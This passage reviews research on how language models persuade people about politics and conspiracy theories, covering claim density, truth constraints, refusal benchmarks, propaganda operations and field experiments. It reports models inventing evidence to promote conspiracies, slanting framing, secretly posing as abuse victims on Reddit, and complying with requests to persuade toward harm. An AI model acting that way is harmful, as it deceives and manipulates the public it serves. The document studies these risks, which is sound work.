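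The gap closed when the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed. The estimated difference between the models and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way. An unrestricted model answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. With the restrictions, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

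### The claim-density explanation

Based on these results, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues attributed the models' lead to *claim density*, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. They compared 13 groups of conversations, each with a different kind of persuader. The average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent.

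The 2025 experiments had found a similar pattern. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points, and instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce larger effects. That correlation was 0.77, but plausible values ranged from 0.09 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open why the number of claims would matter. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. In that case, false claims would be as useful as true ones. But if a person needs only one convincing argument, a short, accurate message that included it might persuade them just as well.

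The correlation across groups does not show that making more claims causes more persuasion. The researchers assigned participants to persuaders at random, so the effect of each kind of persuader is real, but they did not control the number of claims in that comparison. Persuaders who make many claims may also write more, answer faster and know the subject better. The experiment with slower models comes closer to a test because the researchers changed the models' output, but they changed length, speed and the number of claims together. Participants' ratings give some support to the claim-density account, because scores for strong arguments and for learning something fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as scores for feeling understood or enjoying the conversation. A cleaner test would keep length and speed the same and vary only the number of claims.

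The number of checkable claims does not seem to fully explain persuasiveness, and skilled people may persuade more with each claim. The coached debaters made only about five per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed-down models, which made 12. Across all the conversations in the first two studies, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than models that made the same number of claims, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

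The difference between 0.89 and 0.75 also deserves caution because it rests on 13 groups and the fact-checking program's mistakes add error to the count of accurate claims. That error would weaken the count's correlation with persuasion even if accuracy helped. The safer conclusion is that the researchers found no sign that accuracy helps, since accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion in their data.

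### Differences between developers

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. The two issues were whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 and whether immigrants without legal status should be eligible for in-state college tuition. They measured the share of people on a given side, so their figures are percentage points of the sample and can't be compared with shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.

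In their second experiment, run in November 2025, every model argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows the results with a plain instruction to persuade and with the fact-heavy instruction from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments.

| Model | Overall effect | Plain instruction | Fact-heavy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
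| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude models also came first in an earlier experiment in August. These models are a year old and the margins of error are wide, so the ranking is less informative than the effect of asking for facts, which nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect. Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. They found no relation between the use of named sources and numbers and how far people's views moved. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest relation.

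This counts against the idea that more evidence always persuades better. It does not refute the claim-density account, because the ratings measured how prominent sources and numbers were, and a conversation can contain many claims without citations. For calls to action, the causation may also be reversed, since a model is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already changing their mind.

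Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with real campaign material. On tuition, the chatbots in the August experiment produced an effect of 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The video lasted at most a minute, while a typical chatbot wrote over 600 words. The models agreed to argue the assigned side in every August conversation. In November, Claude refused once and discussed both sides instead.

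### Whether people notice inaccurate claims

After each conversation, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as often as from accurate ones. The correlation could be low partly because few people suspected anything, but even then, someone relying on instinct would be unlikely to catch a false statistic.

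Warning people that a model is biased can make them harder to persuade without making them better at judging its arguments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economics with ChatGPT. It persuaded them less if they had first read that it was biased against their party. But ChatGPT was arguing against beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, so the warning helped people keep beliefs that were probably wrong.

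### From opinions to actions, and how long the effects last

Changing an opinion is easier than getting someone to act on it, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behavior, including signing petitions. The conversations that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that led to action, and adding more information worked less well for action than for opinion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while a model instructed to explain what donations achieve increased it by 21.3 pence.

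Most of the effect on opinions fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the issues again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the political conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

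A lasting shift of 1.9 points from one conversation of about 14 minutes is still notable, and it suggests that participants were not just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The early figures matter more for a campaign, because a conversation in the last week before a vote only needs to work for a few days. The experiments do not show whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

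## Whether models can argue for falsehoods as effectively as for truths

People in the persuasion experiments rarely noticed when a model's claims were inaccurate, but true claims could still have an advantage. They usually have more and better evidence, and people tend to respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. If these tendencies outweigh other influences, a model will persuade more people when it argues for something true than when it argues for something false. Heavy use of models by every side would then spread accurate beliefs on balance.

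On the other hand, a liar has more material to choose from. Real studies of the minimum wage disagree with one another and come with ranges and caveats, while an invented survey of Ohio diners can show exactly what the campaigner needs. If readers can't check evidence during a conversation, made-up evidence may persuade them as well as real evidence, or better.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

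*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 American adults, using conspiracy theories as a stand-in for false claims. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75, because committed believers and committed skeptics differ in many other ways. They then randomly assigned each person to talk with a model that promoted the theory or one that debunked it, and asked for a new rating afterward.

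Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that no longer refused harmful requests. It was instructed to argue as a confident expert and allowed to invent evidence. One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. The model cited "classified documents" and independent laboratories that had supposedly found barium and aluminum in the air, and the participant's belief rose from 49 to 99.

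On average, belief rose 13.7 points when the model promoted the theory and fell 12.1 points when it debunked it. The difference in size could be due to chance. Study 2 repeated the experiment with standard GPT-4o. Belief still rose by about 12 points and fell by about 13, so OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference.

Large changes in belief were more common after debunking than after promotion, an advantage for truth that the averages don't show. In Study 1, debunking moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, compared with 8 percent for promotion. Promotion more often produced small shifts. It seems to have left many people thinking the theory might have some truth to it, whereas debunking led a smaller group to largely abandon it.

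Two features of the design make the near-tie less certain. None of the experiments had a control group that skipped the persuasive conversation. Random assignment makes the gap of about 26 points between the two groups in Study 1 reliable, but it does not show how much of the gap came from promotion and how much from debunking. If writing down their doubts makes people a few points more skeptical, promotion was more effective than it appears and debunking less so. Conspiracy theories are also an imperfect stand-in for falsehoods. One common topic was the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which nobody has conclusively proved or disproved.

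After the second rating, everyone who had talked to a promoting model learned that it might have used false information, then talked to a fresh model that had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In Study 1 this lowered belief by 17.7 points, leaving people nearly 6 points more skeptical than at the start. So the new beliefs were easy to correct, at least within minutes and by a model that had seen the whole conversation. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get such a quick and specific correction.

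### What happens when the model has to be accurate

In Study 3, the researchers tested a *truth constraint* on standard GPT-4o. They removed the permission to invent evidence and told the model that it must "always use accurate and truthful arguments". An automated fact-checker with web access then scored its claims from 0 to 100. Of the claims supporting a conspiracy theory, 5.9 percent scored below 40, compared with 26.5 percent for the unguarded model in Study 1.

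Under this instruction, truth did have an advantage. The effect of promoting a theory fell by about two-thirds, to 4.55 points, while debunking worked as well as before.

Part of the drop occurred because the model did not promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. Where the model did argue as instructed, it kept 64 percent of the effect that standard GPT-4o had without the constraint, or between 7 and 8 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall drop largely to the model's failure to comply, but a rough calculation from their figures suggests that weaker arguments account for slightly more of it.

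This result seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. The topics may explain the difference. A model arguing about tax or immigration has plenty of true facts to use on either side, so fabrication adds little, whereas one arguing that the moon landing was faked quickly runs out of them. If that is right, a truth constraint will help most with claims that are plainly false and least with ordinary political disputes. It would stop a model from inventing the Ohio survey, but not from citing the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of 1.3 million lost jobs while leaving out the 17 million raises.

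### Misleading with accurate statements

Even with the truth constraint, the model increased belief in conspiracy theories. In each of the first three studies, most of what the models promoting the theories wrote was accurate. When Costello and colleagues looked only at the quarter of these conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3.

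Psychologists call this *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The assassination of President Kennedy, a common choice among the participants, shows how it can work. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that Kennedy was probably killed as a result of a conspiracy. But the committee relied heavily on a sound recording, and a panel of scientists rejected its reading of the recording in 1982. A model that mentions only the committee's conclusion has written nothing false, and a fact-checker who checks one sentence at a time would approve the text, which is a serious problem for filters.

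Models can also slant a text without anyone asking them to deceive. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations three favorable and three unfavorable facts about a decision in each of 160 made-up scenarios, and used two prompts with the same facts. One prompt asked for a plain summary to support the decision. The other gave the model a role in an institution and a goal, such as getting more people to sign up for a financial product. Neither prompt told the model to hide anything.

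The models hardly ever dropped unfavorable facts because of the goal, but they did change the order and wording. They put favorable facts ahead of unfavorable ones more often, by about 4 to 17 percentage points depending on the model. They also used wording more favorable to the institution, such as changing a maximum cost of $8,900 to "just $8,900". This shift in framing ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The scores describe the texts rather than their effect on readers, which may be small. But since all the facts were present and true, a truth constraint would not have corrected the slant.

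### Newer models and what people would post

In Study 4, Costello and colleagues used four of the most advanced models available at the time, with their normal safeguards. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote a conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Supporting claims rated false | Change in belief (points) |
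|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to argue for the theory, it argued against it in 62.5 percent of the conversations and openly refused in another 15.6 percent, so the people it was supposed to persuade became more skeptical. The researchers had not given it a truth constraint, so this behavior must have come from OpenAI's training or safeguards. A leading model can evidently resist this kind of request, though in early 2026 three out of four did not.

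The share of false claims was about half as large for Claude as for Grok or Gemini, but Claude raised belief at least as much. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but it doesn't support the idea that making more false claims makes a model more persuasive. Promoting falsehoods was also not consistently more or less effective than debunking them. Debunking moved people 17.1 points with Claude, 18.5 with Grok and 25.3 with Gemini, while promotion moved them more than debunking did with two of the models and much less with the third.

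Study 4 also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion of people who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share one against it rose by 22.2. Promotion raised the proportion who would probably share a supporting post by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but all three increases could be due to chance. Even when the researchers counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, debunking changed people's posting intentions about three times as much as promotion did.

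People may be less willing to tell their friends than a researcher that the moon landing might have been faked, because they worry about looking foolish. This reluctance would slow the spread of a false belief from person to person, although nobody posted anything, and stated intentions are only a rough guide to behavior. It offers less protection in a polling booth, where no one is watching, or against a campaign that posts its own material.

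### Where people can tell the difference

Experiments can avoid disputes about what is true by using quiz questions with known answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took an online quiz for a reward while a persuader argued for a right or a wrong answer. In both cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who had money at stake. Its arguments for right answers raised people's accuracy, and its arguments for wrong answers lowered it.

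Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied when being right makes a model more persuasive. Psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, rated their confidence, and then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The early conversations covered questions on which the students felt very sure. In the very first, when the model disagreed with a student, it changed the student's mind 84 percent of the time if it was right and 57 percent if it was wrong. The last conversation covered a question on which the student had little confidence, and being right no longer helped. In the first experiment, the model succeeded in this last conversation 82 percent of the time with false answers and 76 percent with true ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

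So truth seems to help when the listener already knows enough to recognize it. That is a problem for contested topics, since few voters know much about subjects like the elasticity of employment. Costello and colleagues studied only people who were unsure, which may be one reason they found so little difference. But confident people can be persuaded of falsehoods too. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues had the model argue against correct answers that students were, on average, 95 percent sure of. It talked them out of the answer in 42 percent of the conversations, while a hint that named the wrong answer without arguing for it worked 17 percent of the time.

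Students learned to distrust a bad adviser if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. After four rounds, an adviser that had always been right then persuaded 67 percent of them of a false answer, while one that had always been wrong persuaded 21 percent. When students didn't see the correct answers, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, which is not a reliable difference. Voters rarely get this kind of feedback on political questions. They don't find out the next day whether a chatbot was right about the minimum wage, and often they never do.

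Models can sometimes argue effectively for the truth without much evidence, though. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues had a model debunk conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within days of each event. The model lowered belief by about 7 points in both cases, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. In the Trump case, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, and the model relied less on facts than it does with older theories. It more often pointed out how little was known and asked people what evidence would change their minds. Nobody tested how well a model could have promoted the same theories that week, when there was little evidence to contradict them.

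### Refusals and usage rules

GPT-5.2 differed from the other models because of a safeguard inside the model itself. Developers train models to decline some requests, and they also publish rules about how customers may use them. A company can close the account of a customer who breaks these rules, but the model will still write the text unless it refuses or another system blocks the request.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the Attempt to Persuade Eval, a test of such refusals built by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. The test has 600 statements in six categories, including harmless facts and opinions, controversial topics, conspiracy theories and extreme harms such as torture. The tested model is instructed to persuade someone of a statement, then talks to a second model that plays a person who disagrees. A third model decides whether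 each message is an attempt to persuade, and its decisions matched those of human raters 84 percent of the time. Because the test measures whether a model is willing to persuade, not whether it succeeds, researchers can cover topics on which it would be unethical to try to persuade real people.

Models were much more likely to refuse to help with a harmful act than to refuse to persuade someone else to commit it. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with extreme harms, but when asked to persuade someone else to do the same things, it tried in 59 cases. Kowal and colleagues judged that outputs in their test clearly broke the published policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

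*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) has the newest published scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for extreme harms, while Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90 percent of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25 percent on its high one. On conspiracy theories and statements that would undermine human control of AI, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 percent of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models. These models are about a year old, and willingness to argue for such claims can change quickly. In Study 4, GPT-5.2, the next version, resisted most requests to promote conspiracy theories, while Claude Opus 4.6 complied with nearly all of them. The two tests used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

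Models refuse least on the subjects that matter most for public debate. Inspect Evals' *APE*, a version of the test in a public collection of AI evaluations, reports a March 2026 run on three older models.

| Model | Tried to persuade on conspiracy theories | Tried to persuade on controversial topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 96% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 13% | 61% |

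*DeflectBench* (2026), which asks models for fallacious arguments, found a similar pattern. Two of its four models refused most requests, and the other two refused almost none. Claude, one of the two stricter models, refused 54 percent of requests about factual claims but 39 percent of those about contested claims. On contested claims, it more often wrote the argument with a disclaimer, which helps only people who see the original reply.

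Models seldom refuse to argue for one side of a policy question, and this is partly appropriate because such requests are ordinary advocacy. A debating student and a lobbyist may type the same request, so a model that refused it would deprive the student of help. A model that refused one side's requests more often than the other's would also tilt the debate. Requests to invent facts are easier to object to, but models seldom refuse those either. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), researchers asked ten models to write posts supporting fabricated claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 of 540 times, Claude Opus 5 refused 3 of 540, and the other eight models never refused.

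### Models outside the developer's control

Refusals only constrain people who use a model that refuses. Truth constraints have a similar limit because they are lines in the instructions that the operator writes. A newspaper or public agency can include one in its own chatbot to prevent accidental falsehoods, but someone who wants to mislead will leave it out.

When a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts and tighten the safeguards later. People can download *open-weight* models and run them on their own machines, where the developer cannot see the requests or withdraw the copy. Training teaches a model to refuse requests by changing its internal numbers, so someone who can train the model further can also weaken its tendency to refuse.

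Language models often argue for false claims even when no one has weakened their safeguards. In a five-week course project in early 2026, Mutalib Begmuratov ran the Attempt to Persuade test on four open-weight models with 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories, and the models tried to persuade on 85 to 100 percent of them. A campaign also would not need the most advanced model, since Hackenburg and colleagues got a small open model to persuade about as well as GPT-4o.

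Safeguards in the leading chatbots can still reduce casual misuse, and they protect the many people who ask those chatbots questions without seeing the instructions behind them. That protection depends on the company, because most of the models in Study 4 would probably have followed an instruction from their own developer to mislead the public.

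## The risks to public debate and the evidence from outside the laboratory

The argument that language models endanger public debate has several steps: models make misleading claims cheap to produce, the claims reach many people, some of those people believe them, and voters and governments then make worse decisions. The argument fails if any step fails. In most persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to listen to the claims, so the experiments tested only whether people who hear a claim come to believe it. Evidence on the other steps comes from propaganda campaigns, elections and a few field experiments. Other harms would not require anyone to change their mind.

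### Cheaper propaganda

Propaganda campaigns used to need a large staff. At the height of Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election, 400 people at the Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 posts, memes and other items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) measured what changed when a Russian-backed operation began using a language model. The operation ran DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and listed invented journalists. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles almost word for word from sites such as the Gateway Pundit and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Then they began using a model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers dated the switch to September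 20 because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes. One note named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the author, and another described the article as favoring Republicans and portraying Democrats negatively, as instructed.

Wack and colleagues analyzed 22,889 articles that a website published from April to November 2023. After the site began using a language model to rewrite articles, it published 2.4 times as many a day as in its busiest earlier period. In a survey experiment, the rewritten articles were about as persuasive as the older ones. The operators may have made other changes at the same time, such as hiring staff, so the model may not account for the whole increase.

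The researchers also concluded that the site covered a wider range of subjects. They measured the mix of topics within each article using entropy, which is zero for a single topic and rises as the article covers more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles became more mixed, which doesn't necessarily mean the site covered more subjects. The change in sources is better evidence. A model could give a neutral news story the slant the operators wanted, so they no longer had to rely on sites that already shared it.

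Most of these rewritten news articles probably served to make the site look genuine. Its real purpose was to launch more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated the false story that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. However, the study does not show that a model wrote the stories that spread.

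OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned give a similar picture. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed at foreign news outlets. The Russians ran a fake research organization, the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees did research for the center in good faith and appear to have written much of what it published. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

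OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. It was the first campaign at that level OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. The campaign's reach is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive the model was.

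The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches to editors. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. They did better when they reached an existing outlet's audience than when they posted comments themselves. OpenAI concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier.

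These reports cover only campaigns that used OpenAI's products and that OpenAI caught. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in them, and careful groups are harder to catch. The reports show that propagandists use language models, but they cannot show how common this is or how well the best campaigns work.

### The attention bottleneck

Simon argues that persuading people is the "easy" part and that getting their attention is harder. He cites *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The estimate accounts for both the cost of getting a message to people and the chance that they accept it. The saving is substantial, but a model can write the text for almost nothing,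 so most of the remaining cost is presumably the cost of reaching people, which AI has not removed.

Few people seem to want to talk to an AI about politics. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to do so.

Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters. These chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted to hear from more voters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites figures from a single campaign, in which only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

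A rough calculation shows how few votes a large laboratory effect might produce in a real campaign. If a campaign texts 100,000 voters, about 1,700 reply and 170 to 340 have a long conversation. Based on Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the campaign might gain at most about three votes per hundred conversations, or 5 to 10 votes in total. Shorter exchanges might add a few more, although people who answer a campaign's texts may already support it.

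Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This counts against a large effect but cannot rule out a small one, because polls miss for many reasons and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. AI-generated advertisements are also very different from conversations with a chatbot.

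His evidence on foreign propaganda is out of date. He points out that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, from 2024, scored above 2 on the six-point scale, but the Russian campaign in Latin America scored 5 a month before he wrote. Its operators relied mostly on older methods, so the campaign is weak evidence that AI persuasion works outside experiments.

### An eight-week field experiment

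*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test of the attention argument. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

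| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a yes-or-no policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's views are spread. If it were 25 points on a 100-point scale, the open conversation would have moved people's views by 9 points, which is close to the usual laboratory result. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion would have moved them by less than 1 point, an effect that is hard to distinguish from zero in an experiment of this size.

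The stealth figure is an average over everyone in that group, including people who rarely or never brought the policy up. It therefore depends on both how often the chatbot had an opening and how persuasive it was when it did. This is an advantage for estimating the danger to an election, since voters also choose what to talk about. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. A chatbot that kept raising the policy itself might have had more influence, but its users would have been more likely to notice and leave.

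### The Reddit experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and can award a point to a reply that changes their mind. In 2024 and 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used anonymous accounts to secretly post replies written by GPT-4o. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of the forum's users for how often they changed minds.

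This result is stronger than the one OpenAI got in an internal test with arguments similar to those on the forum. Hired raters in that test placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile. But the Zurich accounts had an advantage because they lied about who was writing. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Readers may have given extra weight to what they believed was personal experience, so the result cannot show how well the arguments alone would have worked.

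A model can also rank in a high percentile with a modest success rate, because many users of such a forum seldom change anyone's mind. Everyone who posts there has asked for counterarguments, so the experiment avoided the attention bottleneck. The experiment shows that a model can persuade people who are looking for a debate and do not know they are talking to a machine.

The main ethical objection was that the forum's users had not consented to an experiment. They had given their time, and sometimes shared personal experiences, believing they were talking to other people. The forum's rules also prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The invented identities made the deception worse, since some exploited sympathy for victims of abuse. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the AI comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed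 (2026) analyzed how the accounts used identity and authority in these comments.

Linch agrees that the experiment was unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, because real manipulators would lie too. Laboratory researchers tell participants the truth afterward and avoid the cruelest tactics, so they may underestimate what a model can do for someone without those scruples. Even so, Linch puts more weight on the lack of visible effects in the world, and judges current models somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense.

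### When a small effect could matter

Small effects can decide close elections. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. At the response rates above, a campaign that texted 5 million voters would have 8,500 to 17,000 long conversations and gain roughly 250 to 500 votes. A gain of that size would matter in an election as close as Florida's, but such elections are rare, and a campaign seldom knows in advance that it is in one. The opposing campaign can also buy the same technology.

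A second possibility is that models have more influence on obscure issues. A chatbot might supply most of what a voter reads about a local water bond, whereas in a presidential race it competes with years of news and advertising. Jones and colleagues' quiz experiments fit this idea, since being right gave the model no advantage on questions where students had little confidence. Swinging the result would also be easier, because a few hundred votes can settle a local question. But people seldom ask chatbots about obscure issues, and documented cases of AI swinging such a vote are lacking.

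The argument that repeated use would have a larger effect seems weaker after Kalla's experiment, which tested repeated use for eight weeks. But people may use the same chatbot for years, and a small effect could build up. It could also fade as quickly as it forms, as most of the effect of a single conversation does.

Unlike campaigns, the companies that run popular chatbots have users who come to them. Huxiu's commentary argues that if people use one AI service for searching, shopping and political information, even a small effect per conversation would give its owner great power. If a company secretly slanted a chatbot with 20 million users and achieved the 1-point effect from Kalla's experiment, about 200,000 people would change their answer to a policy question. The company would risk a scandal if an employee or an outside researcher exposed the slant.

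Such a slant can be hard for outsiders to detect, because a chatbot may give different people different answers. ChatGPT can remember details from earlier conversations and use them when someone asks who to vote for. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit designed to detect any effect of this memory, which an audit using only new accounts would have missed. Just before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies then rated the partisan slant of each answer.

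Campaigns can also try to influence chatbots through the material that chatbots find online. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. This is a practitioner's impression, and what a campaign publishes about its candidate may be accurate. But this tactic avoids the attention bottleneck as the Iranian articles did, by using a source that people already consult.

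### From changed beliefs to worse decisions

The last step in the argument is the hardest to test. Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025), in *Slopaganda*, argue that shaping the information available to a group is a way of making its decisions for it. To show that this has happened, a researcher would have to know what the group would have decided without that influence. The Internet Research Agency's material reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, yet researchers still disagree about its effect.

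Changing someone's mind is also not harmful in itself, since a person who gives up a false belief after talking to a chatbot will probably make better decisions. If both sides of the minimum wage debate use models equally well, their effects on the vote may roughly cancel out, but voters could still end up worse informed, with one group believing in invented job losses and the other in invented gains. That damage would not show up in election results, so the lack of a visible swing in the midterms does not rule it out.

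### A false appearance of consensus

People judge a proposal partly by how many others seem to support it, so a campaign can distort a debate by making a rare view look common, even if nobody finds its arguments convincing. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of AI in propaganda in Taiwan and India. People working against propaganda in Taiwan saw deception as only one part of a wider effort to distort how common certain narratives appear online. AI helped propagandists work across languages and avoid detection.

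The older method was to post the same message from many accounts. Repetition makes a statement seem truer, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*, but identical posts are easy to spot. A language model can reword the message each time, which makes the posts look more like the work of different people. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines this method.

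Several recent campaigns appear to have had this aim. OpenAI banned accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images claiming that new data centers were raising American families' electricity bills. The issue is disputed and many Americans hold the same view, so the deception was about who was speaking. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as invented Americans and Chinese immigrants and asked ChatGPT for code to log in to many accounts automatically. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. Such accounts might still matter if a legislator's assistant reads the replies to a post and concludes that voters care about the issue.

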